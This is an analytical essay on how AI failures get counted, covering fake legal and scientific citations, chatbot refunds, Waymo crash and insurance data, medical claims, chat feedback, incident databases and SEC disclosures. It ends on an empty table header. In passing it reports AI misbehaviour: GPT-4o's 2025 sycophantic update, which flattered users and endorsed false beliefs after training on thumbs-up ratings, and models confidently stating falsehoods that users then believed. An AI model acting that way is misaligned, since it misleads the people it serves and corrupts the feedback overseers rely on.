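*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Courts may catch a larger share, because lawyers benefit from exposing an opponent's fake citations, but measuring the difference would require auditing the filings themselves.

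An audit on this scale needs software, and the software's mistakes can badly distort the result. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. A later check of the papers' source files found a rate of about 0.14%. The first figure was too high because the original method had extracted and classified the references badly. Legal citation checkers can also misclassify genuine citations to obscure cases. When Liu and colleagues tested one on 132 genuine citations that were missing from a free case-law database, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinations.

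Even fairly good citation-checking software would need a person to confirm its findings. Suppose 100 of 10,000 citations are fake, and the software flags 84 of those and 2% of the genuine ones. Then 198 of its 282 flags, or about 70%, are false alarms.

### Fake citations with no proven link to AI

A court can usually establish that a cited case doesn't exist. Finding out where the citation came from is harder, and judges often don't need to. In October 2026, by Vaquill's count, the list gave the AI tool as "Implied" for 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers and "Unidentified" for another 145. Anyone who uses the list to study AI failures should report those 321 entries separately from the 117 that name a tool.

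A case list may name an AI tool even when it is unclear whether AI caused the error. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case, and the judge accepted that the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. Charlotin lists Bloomberg Law as the AI tool, but the service could have introduced the error through an ordinary data mistake. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI.

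Sometimes the person responsible for an error denies that AI was used. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain them, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a company called Axis Intelligence included the case in its tracker of AI failures, even though the tracker's published rules exclude fakes of unknown origin.

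But the denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used. In March the same court had rejected a divorce lawyer's brief as "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). That lawyer also denied using AI at first but later admitted it, according to Divorce.law, a website relaying a local television report.

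Courts can also fail to attribute errors to AI. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether a brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin ran it through his own citation checker and found at least two. Other AI-generated fakes probably pass as typing errors or a junior colleague's carelessness, and those are never recorded in an AI database.

The size of a penalty is a poor guide to how serious the failure was. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, largely because the lawyers had stood by the fake cases when challenged. In 2026 a federal appeals court ordered another lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Some of the largest sums are the opponent's legal bills, so the same mistake could lead to a larger penalty if the opponent's lawyers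 charged higher hourly rates. An Illinois firm and one of its partners, for example, had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fakes.

### Refunds and compensation

A refund seems closer to an admission of failure, because the company agrees to pay it. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to return part of its fee for an A$440,000 report to the Australian government after admitting that it had used generative AI, according to press coverage quoted by Willison (2025). The report, on a system for penalising welfare recipients, contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The government had already accepted and published it when Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and the press reported them.

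Deloitte gave up the last instalment of its fee, while the department said the report's recommendations still stood. The amount it gave up therefore depended on how the contract divided the payments, not on how many references were false or how much harm they did. If nobody had noticed that sources were invented, Deloitte would presumably have kept the whole fee.

Companies can also refuse to pay for a failure they acknowledge. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could buy a normal ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon.

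Moffatt turned down the coupon and went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not establish what kind of software the chatbot used, so it may not have been a language model. Until the ruling, a count of refunds would have left out this failure, even though the airline's own staff had confirmed it. The count would also leave out any passengers who received the same advice and gave up after the first refusal.

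Refund policy can produce very different refund counts for systems that fail equally often. Suppose two shops use the same chatbot, and each has 1,000 customers who receive a wrong answer. At each shop, 100 of them complain, as do 50 customers who received a correct answer. One shop refunds everyone who complains, because checking costs more than paying, and records 150 refunds. The other pays only customers who saved a screenshot of a wrong answer, and records 40. An evaluator comparing refunds would conclude that the first shop's chatbot was nearly four times worse.

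Bargaining and publicity also distort refund figures. A large customer can press for a refund by threatening to leave, and a company may pay a doubtful claim to avoid a news story. If the second shop relaxed its rules after bad press, its refunds would rise even if its chatbot had improved. Refunds are more informative when compared within one company whose policy stays the same, and even more so if staff record why they paid.

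### Waymo's crashes per mile

Crash rates can be calculated for driverless cars because both the distance driven and the number of crashes are recorded. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, knows how far its cars have driven, and American regulators require it to report crashes. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

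An earlier study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), explains how such a comparison works. The researchers took the cars' crashes from the company's reports to the regulator and estimated the human rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same cities. They limited the comparison to similar roads and adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most. They counted every crash a car was involved in, whoever caused it. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury or death.

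Human crash rates are hard to measure because people don't report all their crashes. The US road safety agency estimated in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe and colleagues, 2023) that the police never hear of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure somebody. For minor damage, this could make a driverless fleet look worse than human drivers when it is actually safer. A fleet that had as many property-damage crashes as people do, but reported all of them, would appear to have two and a half times as many.

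Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human figure for injury crashes. The correction makes Waymo look better, but Waymo has fewer injury crashes even without it. For every 100 injury crashes human drivers have after the correction, Waymo has 18 over the same distance. Without the correction, the human figure is 68, and Waymo has about 74% fewer.

Critics also object that Waymo's employees chose the methods, although outsiders can check the crash reports. They point out that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over 270 million miles.

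Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo recalled its software that December. Each pass was a failure by a legal standard, but none would appear in a comparison of injury crashes.

### Liability claims against Waymo

A crash count includes collisions in which another driver hits a stationary Waymo. Liability insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility, because people file them to get payment from the party at fault. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) uses these claims to compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers. Waymo worked on the comparison with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers.

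Di Lillo and colleagues examined claims by other people against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. They estimated the human rate from more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles of private driving, adjusted to the places where Waymo operates. At that rate, human drivers would have produced about 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injury over the same distance. Waymo had 9 and 2, which is 88% and 92% fewer. Old cars explain little of the gap, because the reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety technology.

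However, two injury claims are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. Even if the human figure of 26 were exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99% because of chance alone. Both injury claims were still open when the study was published, and people can file claims long after a crash.

The number of claims also depends on how willing people are to make them. A human driver may pay for a dented door themselves to keep their insurance premium down, which makes human driving look safer than it is. Somebody hit by a Waymo may be more willing to claim because a rich company owns the car. But Waymo's cameras record every collision, so the company can defeat doubtful claims that a human driver's insurer would have paid, which would lower Waymo's claims without any difference in driving. The insurance data are private, so outsiders cannot easily test these possibilities,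 and employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the study.

But these effects could explain the whole difference only if they made people injured by Waymo's cars about 13 times less likely to end up with a counted claim than people injured by human drivers. Nothing in the way people claim against Waymo makes that plausible. A gap of 10% or 20% would be much less convincing, since a small difference in willingness to claim could produce it.

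### Malpractice claims and medical negligence

To find out how well claims match failures, researchers need to examine both people who claimed and people who didn't. The Harvard Medical Practice Study did this for patients in New York State hospitals in 1984. Nurses and other trained staff screened a random sample of about 30,000 hospital records, and physicians reviewed the records they flagged for injuries caused by medical care and for negligence. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) then matched the patients to a statewide file of malpractice claims.

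The physicians identified 280 patients with an injury due to negligence, only 8 of whom had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, Localio and colleagues estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim, or about one in 65. The other 39 of the 47 claims in the main sample involved patients in whose records the physicians had found no negligent injury.

The statewide totals alone would have made the system look much better. New York had about 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries. Assuming that every claim was justified would put the reporting probability at 13%, more than eight times too high. At a reporting probability of 1.53%, negligent injuries account for only about 416 of the claims. The other 88% were false reports by the study's standard.

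That standard is open to dispute, because physicians who reviewed the same record often disagreed about negligence, and a hospital record may omit facts that emerge later in a lawsuit. Some of the 39 claims may therefore have been justified. But even if all 39 were, only 47 of the 319 negligently injured patients in the sample, or about 15%, would have filed a claim.

Payment didn't distinguish claims with merit from those without it very well either. Brennan, Sox and Burstin followed the sample's claims for about ten years in *Relation between Negligent Adverse Events and the Outcomes of Medical-Malpractice Litigation* (1996). Patients received money in 5 of the 9 closed cases with a negligent injury, and in 10 of the 24 in which the reviewers had found no injury from medical care. The severity of the patient's disability predicted payment better than negligence did.

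A larger study, *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), was more favourable to the malpractice system. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Patients received money in 73% of claims involving an injury from medical error, compared with 28% of those involving no error. Paid claims may therefore be a better signal of failure than claims as a whole. But because the study started from insurers' files, it could not count injured patients who never claimed. An earlier study in Utah and Colorado, which started from hospital records as the New York one did, found that 97% of patients injured by negligence had not sued.

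## How many failures do users complain about?

Chat transcripts contain signs of many failures that never reach a court or an insurer, since telling a chatbot that it got something wrong takes far less effort than an appeal or a lawsuit. Even so, most failures in chats seem to pass without comment. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT and concluded that users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of those that went wrong.

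### Visible and invisible failures

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. Its users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for agreeing to the release of their anonymized conversations. Potts and Sudhof kept the English ones, removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit chats, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, gave each conversation one of four labels.

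| Label | Meaning | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The user reacted, for example by correcting the model, showing frustration or repeating the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | The user reacted to some problems but not to others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible | The output was wrong, off-target or inadequate, and the user did not react | 49,368 | 79% |
| None | The conversation succeeded | 37,443 | – |

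Potts and Sudhof write that a company looking only for overt signs of failure would catch 12% of cases. That figure is a little low, because users also reacted to part of what went wrong in the mixed conversations. A perfect detector of user reactions would flag 21% of the failed conversations, although in about two-fifths of those it would miss some of the problems.

Three types of invisible failure were each more common than all the visible failures combined. The most common was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user stops writing before the problem is solved. In a silent mismatch, the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, such as explaining how to pause a subscription when the user wanted to cancel it, and neither side mentions it. In a confidence trap, the model states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Less often,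 the conversation drifts off the subject, repeats itself without progress, recovers only partly from a mistake, or includes a contradiction that the model never acknowledges.

Visible failures were most closely associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. Users who ask for a historical date can't test the answer this way.

### How reliable is the 79%?

The AI labels are the weakest part of the study. Three models first tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. The labeller then saw only a summary of the tags. With this method, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed well on which conversations had failed and how visibly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When both models read the conversations directly, kappa fell to 0.62, and for the walkaway it fell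 from 0.81 to 0.16.

Two labellers given the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong, so the lower figures are a better guide to how uncertain the labels are. Potts and Sudhof read samples themselves to develop the categories, but they don't report how often people agreed with the final labels.

The labeller may have been too strict, since merely inadequate answers counted as failures. But AI judges also overlook faults that users point out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model turn 500 good answers into 2,000 flawed ones by altering each in four ways, such as swapping cause and effect. Another model then tried to improve each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment on the error and once without. In 205 cases, the larger of the two models tested fixed the error only when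 it had the comment. An AI judge comparing the two versions preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time.

The length of the conversations matters even more. By coincidence, 63% of them also consisted of one message and one answer. Someone who leaves after one answer can't react in the chat, so almost any failure there is invisible by definition. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several user messages, the invisible share fell to 50%. Nearly all the 13,189 failures with a reaction must have been in these longer conversations, which therefore contained roughly as many invisible failures. This means that most of the 49,368 invisible failures came from chats that ended after a single answer. The 50% figure is more relevant for people who stay in the conversation.

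The models in WildChat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, are also old, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. The re-run is therefore good evidence that models improved, but it doesn't measure whether people now complain more. The improvement may also be overstated, because Opus 4.6 graded its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and could have missed mistakes that it would have made too.

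Both authors work at Bigspin AI, and they recommend their categories to companies for monitoring AI products. They may therefore have a commercial interest in concluding that ordinary monitoring misses most failures. They have published their data and code, so others can check the labels.

A user can notice a failure without making a complaint that anyone counts. When a user types "that's wrong" to the model, the company learns of it only if a person or a program reads the transcript.

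### Why people say nothing

Some users don't complain because they don't notice the failure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In some, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI, including conspiracy theories that they then acted on. These users usually hadn't recognised that the beliefs were false, and they gave the conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that conflicted with their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. Those users often said in the chat that they regretted it.

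Others notice a bad result but don't blame the AI. They may think they worded the question badly, or blame something else, as the chief constable did when he told MPs that the invented football match came from a Google search. People who never used the system themselves, such as patients whose medical notes contain an error, may not know that AI was involved.

A third group knows that the AI failed but doesn't expect reporting it to help. Dai and colleagues point out that people may find reporting too much trouble or not know they can do it. Correcting the output is often quicker than reporting it. Some people just stop using the product, especially if it is free and a competitor's chatbot is easy to switch to.

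These reasons affect some failures more than others. Many complaints will be about broken code and ignored instructions, which users can see for themselves, and relatively few will be about plausible falsehoods. A developer who fixed only what users complained about could end up with a system whose remaining mistakes were mostly ones that people believe.

### Rephrasing, leaving and coming back

Since so few people complain outright, companies also look for implicit feedback, meaning signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what users do or write next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand. They counted four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, saying the answer was wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something the answer had left out. In 34 WildChat conversations with more than one user message,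 30 of the second messages contained positive or negative feedback. But when they used GPT-4o mini to detect feedback in the full conversations, it found only 36% of the cases, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Negative feedback may not indicate a failure, even when software detects it correctly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted negative feedback from real chats and used a model to classify it as general, meaning it would apply to anyone who asked the same question, or personal. For example, feedback is personal when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback was classified as general. A human reviewer agreed with the model on 86% of a sample.

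The usual signals all have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| What the user does | If the system failed | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | The user has changed their mind or wants a variation |
| Leaves | The user gave up, or believed a wrong answer | The user got what they needed |
| Makes contact again | The problem was not solved | The user has a new question |
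| Gives a thumbs-down | The answer was wrong or unhelpful | The answer was correct but unwelcome |

Praise can mislead too. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users thanking models for complying with requests that they should have refused.

A simple count of written complaints can also mislead, because it gives a serious fault the same weight as a feature request. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 107 comments that clinicians submitted over about three months on Hyperscribe, an AI tool for writing medical notes. Some led engineers to change the software, for example so that it could distinguish a patient's past medication from a current order. Others requested new features, such as a button to resume recording, or came from clinicians who expected a field to fill itself in when it was designed to need a manual step. Another category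 covered complex faults that needed longer investigation, such as data from one patient contaminating another's record.

Companies are most tempted to misread the signal of customers leaving, because they can count everyone who doesn't come back as a success. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 1,000 enquiries and resolves 700. Of the 300 customers it fails, 60 contact the shop again, as do 35 of the satisfied customers with new questions. The shop records 95 repeat contacts and reports that its chatbot resolved 90.5% of enquiries, when the true figure is 70%. If the shop then hides its phone number and only 20 of the 300 get through, the reported figure rises to 94.5%, even though the chatbot hasn't improved and 40 more people are left without help.

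A short follow-up survey, or a random audit of conversations that ended without a complaint, would show how many customers had given up. The survey could undercount them, because people who have given up on a company may not answer its questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings can hide a failure that public complaints quickly expose, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how the update was released with this flaw.

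Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the ratings and usage of two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions.

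The A/B test numbers were a poor check because they relied partly on user ratings, which had also helped to cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A test that uses the same ratings will tend to favour a model that has learned to please the people giving them.

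OpenAI says the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, slightly later than Dai and colleagues report. The company watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the next day that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day.

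By then users had been posting examples for days. Dai and colleagues cite posts in which ChatGPT endorsed the idea of a flat Earth, and others complaining that it had got worse at quantitative tasks. Some people were experimenting with joke prompts or deliberately trying to draw out dangerous replies. Such posts proved that the model could behave this way, but not how often it did in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, mentions 500 million weekly users and thanks those who spoke up. Neither account gives the number of complaints, so we can learn little from the episode about the share of affected users who reported anything.

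### Harms that built up slowly

At about the same time, Reddit threads described people whose long exchanges with ChatGPT had fed what posters called spiritual delusions, in some cases leading to severe mental health crises. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. National publications reported on the cases, but no quick reversal followed.

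One obvious reason is that OpenAI could undo an update, but restoring an earlier version would not undo months of conversation. Dai and colleagues suggest that where people complained also mattered. Likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count, which made it clear that a great many people had the same problem with the same product. Reddit threads and magazine articles told individual stories, which are easier to treat as isolated misfortunes.

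*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers ran their monitoring method on the old posts in the order they appeared, and it raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophancy rollback. However, they had picked the therapy topic themselves, with hindsight. The same test raised no alert when it used topic categories learned from posts up to March 2023.

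More posts about therapy do not necessarily mean more failures, since a fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship were personal stories of how ChatGPT had helped. The complaints that followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI initially retired GPT-4o, are better evidence. Of 1,332 posts complaining about the change in the first week, at least 30.5% involved emotional engagement with the model, though such uses made up only about 1.8% of ChatGPT usage. Their share of complaints was about 17 times their share of use. This ratio is rough because Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the population, but the choice of forum alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

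It is less clear what had failed. Users who grieved for GPT-4o were complaining about its replacement, but their complaints could equally be evidence that GPT-4o had encouraged an unhealthy attachment. We can't tell from the number of complaints which model was at fault.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues argue that finding such problems should not depend on what happens to spread online. They propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and certain patterns lead to action, such as withdrawing an update or opening an investigation.

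Dai and colleagues illustrate the value of the second component with two American systems, neither of which concerns AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints about banks and other financial companies and forwards each one to the company, which has to respond. A customer may get an answer, but the researchers know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns across the complaints. Academics have found worrying trends in the same database, so the bureau could learn more from the complaints than it does.

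Health officials use VAERS, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects, to look for side effects that appear unusually often with a particular vaccine, rather than to resolve each report. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped establish that the risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single report could have revealed. Dai and some of the same colleagues have designed a statistical test to find such over-represented groups sooner, though it has to account for some groups being more likely to report than others.

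Who should run such a scheme for AI depends on its purpose. A developer can look up the conversation behind a report and fix the model, but it can also ignore the findings. An outside body can apply public pressure but may struggle to pay for itself. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's algorithm had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people outside the English-speaking world were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

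A deployer such as a hospital can't alter the model, but it can change how staff use it and press the supplier for improvements. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large American hospital system where doctors used an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The doctors could comment on each draft within the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 consultations and left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred consultations.

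The researchers set aside comments about matters such as formatting and feature requests, leaving 390 that might bear on patient safety. The largest group, 18.5%, concerned medication, including wrong names and doses and vague instructions for tapering off a drug. A hospital could respond immediately by telling doctors to check every prescription in a draft.

The comments are much less useful for comparing specialties or estimating an error rate. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, while one left 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. Sleep medicine accounted for 17.2% of the safety comments, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. If that doctor had worked in cardiology, the same scribe might have appeared to make unusually many errors there instead.

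The notes of the 415 who stayed silent may still have been inaccurate. In a separate survey covering several brands of scribe, some doctors said they had to edit the drafts extensively, and a doctor who corrects a wrong dose has little reason to report it. The hospital could compare a random sample of drafts with the signed notes to find mistakes that doctors had corrected without reporting them. Finding the mistakes that doctors had missed would require recordings of the consultations.

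## What do incident databases and mandatory reports capture?

A doctor's comment on a faulty AI draft normally stays inside the hospital. The public is more likely to hear of such a mistake if a patient talks to a journalist. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe had falsely recorded that Rebecca Green, a urology patient, was taking illegal drugs. A month later her case was listed in the AI Incident Database as Incident 1695. Governments now require companies to report some AI failures directly, though the thresholds are high and the reports are mostly confidential.

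### How the databases build their entries

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article through a web form. An editor reviews it and either attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in March 2025, supported by 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 per incident. Most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. The contents therefore depend partly on what a few people happen to read. By late September 2026, the highest incident number had reached 1,697.

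The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead groups news reports into clusters, each about one event. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined both sources with the AIAAIC Repository, another hand-edited collection. They removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed, and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The two hand-edited collections supplied 2,872 of these. The other 6,129, more than two-thirds of the total, came from the OECD monitor and were missing from the hand-edited collections, even though journalists had written about them.

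A new entry may describe an old event. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, some from earlier periods. In September they added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 for tracking his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader. The reader apparently worked as designed, so the entry records an officer's misuse rather than a system error.

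The AI Incident Database has collected more incidents than it has classified. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes two sets of labels, one for types of harm and one for technical causes. When the database had more than 750 incidents, 214 had labels for harm and 188 had labels for causes, so a search filtered by type of harm would have covered less than a third of the collection. Sources can also disagree about who deployed a system. After hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues count only the organisations that provided or deployed the system.

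### One person or thousands

Rebecca Green's entry concerns one patient. Another entry covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some lost their children to foster care. Paeth and colleagues write that editors must choose whether to treat the scandal as one event or each family's experience as a separate incident. Editors also can't easily say when the scandal began or ended, because nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm to the families continued long afterwards.

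Editors often have to group cases into one entry because the articles don't separate them. An investigation into a series of crashes may give no details of the individual collisions. A rare error in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way, too many for editors to write an entry for each. The AI Incident Database has proposed calling such repeats "variants" of a known incident. It also accepts near harms, such as self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights, so an entry may not involve an injury.

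The number of entries in an incident database doesn't measure the number of failures or victims, because one entry can cover one person or thousands. If nine entries concern one person each and a tenth concerns 10,000 families, the tenth makes up 10% of the entries but 99.9% of the cases. A chart of incidents by industry would give a benefits office that failed those families the same weight as a clinic with one faulty note.

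### Which harms get in

Both databases start from published reports, so they are much more likely to include a failure that makes a good story. Richards and colleagues found that typical entries included Tesla crashes and deepfake scams. A crash happens at a known time and place, and a scam victim can describe what happened and how much they lost. One death can make the news, but a billing error of a few pounds probably has to affect a great many customers before it does.

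Failures without an identifiable victim are much harder to capture. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked her too low, and a feed that slightly favours false stories may not provably change any single user's life. Paeth and colleagues say their editors include harms to society as a whole but find them the hardest to analyse and compare.

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases also overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world. Editors accept sources in other languages, and one recent entry cites a Swiss article in German about a knife attack that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT. But a contributor must first find such an article and recognise it as relevant.

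Companies add little to what journalists have found. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database has tagged official responses from the developers and deployers involved, and Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of new incidents. An entry usually shows that somebody reported a harm, but not what went wrong inside the system.

### AI incidents in securities filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Two research projects have compared these companies' filings with known AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla looked for the incidents themselves and found that companies had specifically disclosed only 1.3% of those checked against later filings. Allmendinger and colleagues, who cite that work, looked more broadly at whether a company had disclosed the type of risk involved.

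The incidents and the filings were sorted into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. An AI model did most of the labelling and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event.

| Was the type of risk in the filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and afterwards | 845 | 44.5% |
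| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor afterwards | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, which is close to the 1.3% in the other project. By the looser test, 49.7% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed by its next filing. That share is much higher because a general warning about inaccurate AI output counts as a match for an incident in which a chatbot misled somebody.

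Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. To check whether this gap arose simply because some companies disclose more risks than others, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. If the type of harm made no difference, companies would have disclosed the risk for about 29% of the harms to society, but the actual figure was 1%. This is most likely because a customer injured by a faulty product can sue, while hardly anyone can sue over damage to public debate.

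A missing disclosure does not prove that a company hid something or broke the law, or that the harm was small, because the SEC's test concerns investors and not the people affected. A single misleading image in Google's search results may harm somebody without mattering to investors in a company of Alphabet's size. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand for only 8 of its 150 incidents, possibly for the same reason.

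The presence of a disclosure also proves little. Nearly half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. When a company had disclosed the risk both before and after an incident, it left the passage unchanged or edited it only in general terms 88% of the time. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mostly because broad warnings about AI became more common, so the drop is not evidence that companies became more open about particular failures.

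This method cannot cover most incidents, because about three-quarters of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which the researchers excluded because it is private, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Who must report what in December 2026

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, because they don't depend on a journalist's interest or an investor's money. But reporting duties differ in whom they cover and what triggers them.

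| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
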